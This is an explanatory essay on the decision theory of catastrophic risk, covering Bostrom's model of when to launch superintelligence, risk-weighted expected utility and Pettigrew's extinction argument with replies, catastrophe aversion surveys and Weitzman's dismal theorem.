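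In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead takes the person-affecting view and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. The 2003 paper had already noted that people who care only about the present generation have reason to want speed as well as safety, so the later paper develops that idea and does not retract the earlier paper.

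His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching and not launching give the same life expectancy when

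(1 − x) × 1,400 = 40

x = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This is the risk cutoff again, with years of life as the measure of value. The general condition for launching is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life also becomes twice as good, the cutoff rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life and doesn't improve its quality, the cutoff falls to 33%. The 97% therefore depends almost entirely on the hope that AI will defeat ageing.

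### The best time to launch

Few people think the choice is between launching now and never launching. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model the risk of a failed launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate s, so after t years it is p₀e^(−st). A person's expected years of life are

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−st)) × 1/m₁

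The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. This total is highest if people wait until the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

and launch immediately if it is already lower. At that point, another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by too little to make up for the 2.5% chance of dying while waiting.

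Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Under the formula, people should then launch when the risk falls to 18.6%, however high it was at the start. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. The wait is shorter if progress is very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, people should launch at once if research removes only 1% of the remaining risk a year, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. If research removes 90% a year, they should wait 1.7 years, by which time the risk is about 1%.

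One commenter on the paper worried that a model that counts only the living would postpone the launch forever, since each year's population would calculate the same delay again. That doesn't happen in the paper's model, because the risk falls each year while the threshold stays the same.

### How the values change the date

Bostrom adds three complications: a discount rate of 3%, a life after AI that is twice as good as life now, and diminishing returns to extra years of life. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, and in every row research removes 10% of the risk a year. The delays are taken from Bostrom, and the now-or-never cutoffs follow from his formulas.

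| | Cutoff for now or never | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk | Delay from 80% risk | Risk at launch, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| Diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

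Discounting has the largest effect on the cutoff. At a 3% rate, most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they add almost nothing, so a successful launch is worth less than twice as much as ordinary life. Discounting can also make very long delays optimal. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 0.1% of it a year, the best delay is 142 years. Fewer than 3% of the people alive today would survive that long in the model, so for people alive today such a delay is almost the same as never launching.

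A better life after AI is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With 3% discounting and 10% yearly progress, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above about 34%. If the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting goes from being a reason to wait to being a reason to hurry, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life to begin.

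The last row reflects that most people value their next ten years more than ten years added to the end of a very long life. Bostrom uses the same kind of utility function as Jones, but applies it to discounted, quality-adjusted years of life instead of consumption. He sets γ at 0.26, based on studies in health economics. He remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. With γ at 0.26, a person would refuse that bet but accept it if the chance of death fell from 50% to 40%. Accepting a 40% chance of death is still very bold. The studies behind the figure also cover ordinary lifespans, not lives of a thousand years.

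All of these models treat safety progress as steady. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once researchers could study artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, and use it in their own work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, then 5% and finally 2%. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause between building AGI and deploying it widely is 1.3 years.

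In this scenario, if people could also build AGI immediately, they should do so and still pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but the benefits would come five years earlier. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Both parts depend on his guesses about how fast safety research would progress. If the burst of progress never came, hurrying towards AGI would improve safety much less, and the case for pausing once it was built would also weaken.

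In another version, people don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. These averages cover starting risks from 1% to 99%, all treated as equally likely.

Better medicine would also be a reason to wait, as it was in Jones's 10,000-year world. With AGI already built and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if ordinary mortality suddenly fell to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence. With a discount rate of 1.5%, it would be almost 15 years. One commenter complained that Bostrom treats this as a variation and never estimates how likely such medical progress is. Replying to another commenter, Bostrom agreed that advances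 in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people for later revival) would lengthen the best delay, but he doubts that they will come quickly or reach enough people.

### Giving priority to the worst off

An average also hides how the best launch date differs from person to person. Consider Bostrom's basic formula with risk falling 10% a year and each person facing a constant yearly chance of death. An 80-year-old with a life expectancy of eight more years does best if the launch happens when the risk is 54%, while for a 20-year-old with 60 more years the figure is 13%. If the risk is 50% today, the 80-year-old should want an immediate launch and the 20-year-old should want to wait almost 13 years. Real 20-year-olds would have reason to wait even longer, since few of them die in the next few decades.

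Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that it generally favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them do not have time to wait. He gives no numbers for this effect, which depends on how much extra weight the worse off get.

When to launch also depends on who counts as worse off. If it is people with few years left, priority goes to the old and the launch should come sooner. If it is people who have lived few years so far, priority shifts towards the young, who have more reason to wait. Bostrom rejects the second view. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment, and sees no reason to give the younger one a stronger claim to it.

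Bostrom takes more seriously the idea that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. This would justify a much longer wait before launch, because the old would already have had full lives, while a failed launch would cut short the lives of the young. He suspects that people hold this view because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value another year after living for centuries.

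### Would the model approve of killing most people?

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. One commenter used this to construct a deal in which, instead of a 97% chance that everyone dies, 97% of people die for certain and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so the simple model ranks both above doing nothing. But almost everyone would consider the certain killing monstrous.

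The commenter added that the gamble is in one respect worse than the killing, because the surviving 3% of humanity could have children and rebuild, while extinction would end everything. Someone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore find it hard to reject the killing but accept the gamble. The problem remains in the timing models, where the best launch date often comes while the risk is still high. With a starting risk of 50% and 5% yearly progress, the risk at the best launch date is still 32%.

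Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that the later models exist because other things matter too. He also said that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the two deals distribute life differently. Everyone shares the same fate in the gamble, whereas the killing leaves a few people with immensely long lives and everyone else dead.

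These are reasonable grounds for treating the two deals differently, but they come from outside the model. If concerns like equality and the wrongness of killing can count against a deal that raises life expectancy, so can the loss of future generations or the fact that nobody agreed to the risk. The 97% figure then describes average lifespans and is little help in deciding what to do.

### How much a little concern for the future changes

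In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he does not regard the person-affecting view as correct, all things considered. He called it one possible part of a more complicated view, worth studying on its own before combining it with others. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research to less careful developers or coming so early that people refuse to pause again when another pause would help more.

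A partial analysis is useful if its results roughly hold once the omitted considerations are added. A commenter tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect about 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. The case for a quick launch is therefore fragile, because existing people can greatly reduce extinction risk by giving up a fairly small share of what they hope to gain.

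Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers the case where only humanity's survival counts. Delaying the launch is then worthwhile as long as another year of safety work adds more to humanity's chance of survival than a year of background extinction risk takes away. If that background risk is 0.1% a year, as Stern assumed, and research removes 10% of AI's risk each year, the launch should wait until AI's risk is below 1%. Starting from a 20% risk, the wait is 29 years, or about eight if the background risk is 1% a year. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he expected selfish actors to accept more.

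Writers disagree about how much people care about future generations. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, citing the debts they leave behind. His critics answer that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change many decades ahead, and that almost any politician would call the end of humanity a catastrophe even if everyone alive died happy. Both can be right, because governments can give future people some weight but less than they give the living. The 10% test suggests that even a modest weight is enough to lengthen a wait from months to years.

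### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström also objects to leaving out future people, and he adds that the model counts people's well-being but ignores most of what they want. Many people want their children to grow up, or want humanity to continue, and would not trade these things for a chance of living to 1,000. Häggström guesses that an ordinary person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse such a chance would justify, would find the question absurd rather than name a percentage. He offers no survey as evidence, but people are entitled to refuse a gamble even when it would raise their life expectancy.

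Bostrom discusses concern for others, though mainly for relatives and friends who are already alive. Grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, and grandchildren may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. No opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue, and including it would lengthen the wait.

Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He distrusts Bostrom's disclaimers too, because a reader in power may remember the comparison with surgery and forget the limits. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which half of a question they publish first.

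A commenter had made a similar point about the surgery comparison, objecting that the model has a planner decide instead of the patient. Bostrom answered that patients make the final decision but still benefit from knowing the odds, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a patient who dislikes the odds can refuse the operation, whereas people who reject the gamble on superintelligence would die with everyone else if it failed.

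## Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

The calculations so far rank gambles by average utility or average years of life. Expected utility allows for caution only through the utilities assigned to outcomes, mostly through diminishing returns. In the first example, the utilities of 100 for the present, 125 for success and 0 for ruin already include any diminishing returns. Someone who agrees with all three numbers but thinks a 20% risk of ruin is too high is therefore breaking the expected utility rule, which some decision theorists think is mistaken.

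### Caution that diminishing returns can't explain

The philosopher Lara Buchak imagines two people who both prefer $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. Under expected utility theory, both preferences imply that the second $50 is worth less to the person than the first, which is true only of Alice.

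The economist Maurice Allais devised a test in 1953 that no choice of utilities can pass. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, uses these gambles:

| | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| B | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| C | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| D | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is much bigger. Most also prefer D to C, because D is certain. If the utility of $0 is zero, preferring A to B means that 0.10 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million). Preferring D to C means that u($1 million) is greater than 0.89 × u($1 million) + 0.10 × u($5 million), so 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). No utilities for the two prizes can satisfy both preferences.

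In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Matthew Rabin found a different problem. Suppose someone turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich they are. Under expected utility, gaining $110 must matter less to them than losing $100, so the utility of an extra dollar has to fall by at least an eleventh over that $210 range. It must fall by another eleventh over each further $210, so once this person is $10,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth about 1% of what it was. They would then have to refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all, which hardly anyone would do.

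Rabin's theorem is weaker support for a rival to expected utility theory than it looks. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to theories outside expected utility too. Rabin suspected that much of people's caution about small bets comes from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

Both results matter for the dispute over γ in Jones's models. Studies of financial risk point to a higher γ than studies of what people pay to stay alive. If some financial caution has nothing to do with diminishing returns, the financial studies overstate γ. Correcting them would raise Jones's cutoffs, unless that caution entered the calculation in some other form.

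### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory adds that caution separately. To value a gamble with two outcomes, start with the worse one and add the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability p of getting it:

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and sets how much weight the person gives to a chance of doing better than the worst case. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of 25%, so someone who values money evenly would pay at most $25 for a coin flip between $0 and $100.

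With more outcomes, ranked from worst to best, each step up is multiplied by r of the chance of getting at least that far:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank as well as its probability. With r(p) = p², the answers people usually give to Allais's test are consistent if $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to them as $1 million.

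In the technology example, going ahead is now at least as good as holding back if (1 − δ)² × 125 is at least 100. That requires 1 − δ to be at least the square root of 0.8, about 0.894, so the risk cutoff falls from 20% to about 10.6%. The table repeats the calculation for the other values of success from the first section.

| Value of success (present = 100, ruin = 0) | Cutoff with expected utility | Cutoff with r(p) = p² |
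|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 125 | 20% | 10.6% |
| 200 | 50% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 68% |

This much risk aversion roughly halves small cutoffs. Jones's 7.1% cutoff for infinite consumption, for instance, falls to 3.6%. Very high cutoffs fall proportionally much less. Bostrom's 97% cutoff for launching superintelligence now or never would still be about 83%, and a 90% cutoff would fall to 68%, which anyone who found a 90% chance of extinction absurd is unlikely to accept. In those cases the assumed size of the gain matters far more than the attitude to risk.

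A person could go further and give all the weight to the worst case, by setting r at 0 for every probability below 1. That person would refuse any gamble with even a slight chance of ruin if a safe option existed. But if every option carried some chance of ruin, they would be indifferent between a 1% chance and a 99% chance. Easwaran (2026) fixes this in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* by allowing infinite weights. Someone following his rule can still put avoiding the worst outcome above everything else, but will prefer a lower chance of ruin to a higher one.

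### Can expected utility absorb the caution?

Defenders of expected utility often reply that Allais's test defines the outcomes too crudely. Winning nothing after passing up a certain million is more painful than winning nothing after a long shot. If these are two different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears. But expected utility would not rule out any set of choices if people could keep dividing outcomes more finely until their choices fitted.

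In 2015 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a systematic way to redescribe outcomes that avoids this danger. He multiplies each outcome's utility by its weight in Buchak's formula and divides the result by the outcome's probability. In the technology example, with a 10.6% risk and r(p) = p², success would count as 112 instead of 125 because people had to gamble to get it. The ordinary expected utility of going ahead is then 0.894 × 112, or 100, the same as in Buchak's theory.

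Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, concedes that this works mathematically but objects that the new utilities make no sense as measures of what a person wants. Her example is a gamble with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 3, a 30% chance of one worth 5 and a 40% chance of one worth 6. With r(p) = p², the new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome has the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from each original utility should change nothing, since the zero point is arbitrary. But the new utilities then become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the worst outcome has the lowest utility again. Buchak calls the result a muddle of two attitudes: how much a person wants something and how they handle risk.

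Her objection is convincing if utilities are supposed to describe desires, but much less so if they only summarise choices. The disagreement matters little for a decision about dangerous technology, because Pettigrew's method reproduces the choices of Buchak's theory and so gives the same cutoff of 10.6%.

Pettigrew also gave a reason to think that only expected utility is rational, which treats the value a person puts on a bet as an estimate of what it will pay. For a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, expected utility gives an estimate of 50, and Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² gives 25. The estimates are the same for a matching bet on tails. However the coin lands, the squared errors for the two bets add up to 5,000 under expected utility and 6,250 under Buchak's formula. Buchak answers that estimates that are worse in this sense don't lead anyone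 to pick an option that turns out worse however the coin lands. Easwaran, too, considers it convenient but inessential to read the value of a gamble as an estimate of its outcome.

Thoma and Weisberg (2019) make a different criticism in *No escape from Allais*. They argue that Buchak's theory applies only to fully described outcomes, and that it then struggles to explain the usual answers to Allais's test. Even a guaranteed million dollars is not a certain outcome, because the winner's later life could still go well or badly. Holding back a technology is also uncertain, because the 100 in the example stands for many possible futures, some of them terrible.

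### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew (2022) starts from those terrible futures in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*. Longtermists think the most urgent global priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to make it good. Pettigrew grants their account of value, in which a future's worth is its total pleasure minus its total pain, and asks what happens if a risk-averse person acts on it.

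He imagines someone with a large sum to give away. That person can leave things as they are, give to the Happy Future Fund, which reduces extinction risk, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

| Future | Utility | Probability if nobody donates |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy (10 billion people for a billion years) | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
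| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. A donation to the Happy Future Fund therefore makes both the happy future and the miserable one slightly more likely.

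Under expected utility, the donation is very good value because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. The donation adds about a billion units, whereas spending the same money on saving a hundred young children from a fatal disease would add about 7,000 years of life.

Pettigrew then sets r(p) = p^1.5. He calls this moderate risk aversion, since a birdwatcher with this attitude would swap a coin flip between seeing 100 new species and none for a guaranteed 36. But the happy future's weight drops from 1,000 in 100 million to about 3, while the miserable future's weight rises from 10 in 100 million to 15, almost five times the happy future's. The Quiet End Foundation becomes the best choice and the Happy Future Fund the worst.

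The argument has four premises:

1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, using some attitudes of the person choosing and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. The person should use their own probabilities and attitude to risk, if these are reasonable, but must use moral utilities, which measure how good each future is for everyone.
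4. As things stand, a moderately risk-averse person who does this will rank the Quiet End Foundation above both alternatives.

Defenders of expected utility will reject the second premise. The third is also open to doubt, because the caution people prefer in their own lives may not be a good guide to choices about all of humanity. Pettigrew expects many readers to object instead to the longtermists' account of value. If art and knowledge are valuable in themselves, for example, they make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With r(p) = p^1.5, that would restore the case for the Happy Future Fund only if it made the happy future more than 2.5 times as good. With a slightly more cautious exponent of 1.6, it would have to make it more than eight times as good. People also want humanity to continue, but Pettigrew thinks they want it to continue in a good state, so counting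 their wishes makes the miserable future even worse.

The fourth premise is more fragile than Pettigrew's tests suggest. He finds that it holds for any probability of extinction, but he tests only powers of p, which shrink tiny probabilities enormously. A birdwatcher who used r(p) = (p + p²)/2 would swap the coin flip for a guaranteed 38 species, which makes them almost as cautious as Pettigrew's birdwatcher. Yet the happy future would keep half its weight and still count about 33 times as much as the miserable one, so the Happy Future Fund would easily come out ahead. Choices about birds or money can't show which function is right for a chance of 1 in 100,000.

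Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion. He says he doesn't know what to make of it and hopes nobody will redirect their donations because of it.

### Why risk aversion needn't favour extinction

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give three replies. Two answer a stronger version of the argument, in which people choose using a combination of the risk attitudes of everyone affected, so even people comfortable with taking risks should favour the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except perhaps when acting as their legal or elected representative.

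They add that the method fails for people who don't exist yet, because today's choices affect who will be born and how cautious those people will be. Suppose that a child born to a couple now would grow up cautious and have either a very happy or a very unhappy life, while a child born to them ten years later would grow up bold and have a satisfactory life. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have made the other choice, because a cautious person would reject the gamble of the earlier birth and a bold person would accept it.

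The remaining reply is that even a strongly risk-averse person has reason to reject the Quiet End Foundation. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two projects reduce the chance of that future equally, the one that replaces it with a good future is better than the one that replaces it with extinction, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

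Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that a quiet end is possible. Voluntary extinction would require every person on Earth to stop having children. The realistic methods, such as war, engineered disease and reckless development of AI, could also leave survivors in misery. The objection is strong on Pettigrew's own numbers, because a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. If the Foundation's work raised that probability by more than this through some side effect, its donors would make the best future less likely and the worst one more likely.

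That defeats the practical recommendation, but Pettigrew is still right that extra weight on the worst outcome is a reason to avoid extinction only if extinction is the worst outcome. Extinction is the worst outcome in the technology example, so risk aversion lowers the cutoff. If an outcome worse than extinction is possible, the effect depends on which choice makes that outcome more likely, and a risk-averse person could accept a higher chance of extinction to avoid it.

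Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found a strange result in Buchak's theory itself. Their example has two inhabited planets, ours and another. There is a 30% chance that both become dystopias worth −100 each, and otherwise both become utopias worth 100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², extinction on both planets has a value of 0, extinction on ours alone −2, and extinction on neither −4. Humanity could also wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it end life on the other planet too, and then go extinct either way.

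Waiting gives an even chance of the result worth 0 or the gamble worth −2, yet the rule values it at −15.5, far below either. The chance of ending up with two extinct planets adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best result than from the worst. Rating waiting so low is a real drawback of the rule, even for people who share Buchak's view of Allais's test.

### One disaster or many separate deaths

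Catastrophe aversion, a different kind of caution, is the view that one event that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Since the number of deaths is the same, the reason might be that a single disaster can destroy a whole community or frighten a whole country.

Economists usually study this question as a choice between risks. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of dying. If their fates are independent, about ten will die, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If they are all on the same ship, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out distribution of deaths, which here means the independent risks.

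Sensible people sometimes give the worst outcome extra weight and sometimes don't. The President and Vice President of the United States don't fly together, so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should all take the same plane if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same as if they split up, and it is much less likely that some of them will have to mourn the others.

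Buchak's formula leads to catastrophe aversion even if every life counts equally. With r(p) = p², saving 990 of 1,000 people for certain is worth 990, while a 99% chance of saving all 1,000 is worth only 980.

Ralph Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a wish to spread risks fairly. Two people are enough to see why. In one plan Ann is certain to die and Ben is safe. In another, each has an independent 50% chance of dying, so there is a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. The expected number of deaths is one in both plans, and most people would call the second plan fairer. If only the number of deaths matters, preferring it means that

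¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

which simplifies to ½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1). Someone who prefers the fairer plan must therefore also prefer a coin flip between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. Wanting equal risks implies a preference for gambling over the number of deaths, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

The conflict depends on the assumption that only the number of deaths matters. Ann and Ben could draw lots, so that each faces the same risk and exactly one of them dies. A person who cares about fairness will prefer the lottery to condemning Ann, but a utility function that counts only deaths rates the two options the same. People who value fairness separately from the number of deaths can therefore want both fair risks and fewer large disasters. Everyone faces the same chance of dying in a human extinction, so that risk is already equal.

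### What people choose in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich review 19 sets of survey results in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one study by Baruch Fischhoff, at least 70% of participants chose a gamble over a guaranteed number of deaths in every version of the question. An early exception is Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott's *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), which tested Keeney's idea and found that a majority preferred one certain death to many small independent risks.

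The wording of a choice has a large effect on whether people take a gamble. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease would kill 600 and asked them to choose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

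These surveys are poor evidence about extinction because most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths and the choices are hypothetical. But they do cast doubt on one assumption in the stronger version of Pettigrew's argument, that most people are risk-averse. People who are careful with their own money often gamble with other people's lives, perhaps because only the gamble offers a chance that nobody will die.

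### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Counting deaths also leaves out the loss of everyone who might have lived later. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills almost everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. He expected most people to disagree.

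Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted anyone who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction uniquely bad.

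Other participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they read that the survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

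| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Perfect future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants concentrate on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term future. Reminding participants of that future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which supports this conclusion. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed after the reminder, so overlooking the future can't be the whole explanation. Many may hold something like a person-affecting view, on which a catastrophe that kills 80% of people already does most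 of the harm. The sterilisation result is less secure, because the difference from the standard version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

Asking people to assume a perfect future changed the most minds, but they were then judging the loss of that future rather than the one they expect. The result shows that people think losing a wonderful future would be terrible, and they can think this and still doubt that the actual future will be wonderful. In Pettigrew's table, this doubt corresponds to a low probability for the long happy future.

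*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which about two-thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. These thresholds don't measure risk tolerance, because the question included no benefit in exchange for the risk.

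The researchers then tried to make the stakes clearer to 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how they divided resources between preventing extinction and current problems such as healthcare and homelessness. People's stated thresholds apparently change easily and have little connection with what they want governments to do.

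## Very small probabilities and unbounded losses

The probabilities in the surveys were several percent, but scientists also debate disasters whose chance may be one in a million or one in a billion. Such cases are easy to handle with expected utility if the loss has a limit, because a small enough probability makes the expected loss small too. But a tiny chance of an unlimited loss can outweigh everything else. A standard economic model has this property, which the economist Martin Weitzman thought was important for understanding climate change.

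### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit to people about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor those future people might be. Weitzman starts with Jones's utility function but omits the constant that sets the value of life relative to death. With today's consumption set to 1, the utility of an extra unit at consumption c is c^(−γ). This function has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that rich and poor people would give up the same share of their consumption to avoid a given percentage risk. With γ at 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99% of it. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit rises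 without limit.

Now suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve centred on today's level. If everyone knows the curve's standard deviation, s, the expected value of the extra unit is

e^(γ²s²/2)

leaving aside pure time preference. With γ at 2, this is 1.6 if s is 0.5, 7.4 if s is 1, about 3,000 if s is 2 and 66 million if s is 3. The result is always finite, but it rises extremely fast.

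In reality nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from limited data. Weitzman treats each scientific study as one observation. After n observations, very large values of s look improbable, but their probability falls only in proportion to 1/s^(n+k), where k stands for what people knew beforehand. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has a fat tail. On a bell curve, the chance of a result ten standard deviations below the average is less than 1 in 10²³. If the standard deviation is estimated from 11 observations, the chance is about 1 in 1.3 million.

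As s grows, its probability falls like a power of s, while the value of the extra unit rises exponentially or faster. The rise in value eventually outpaces the fall in probability, however many observations there are, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem. A firm upper limit on s would keep the expected value finite, but he doubts that anyone knows enough about extreme climates to set one.

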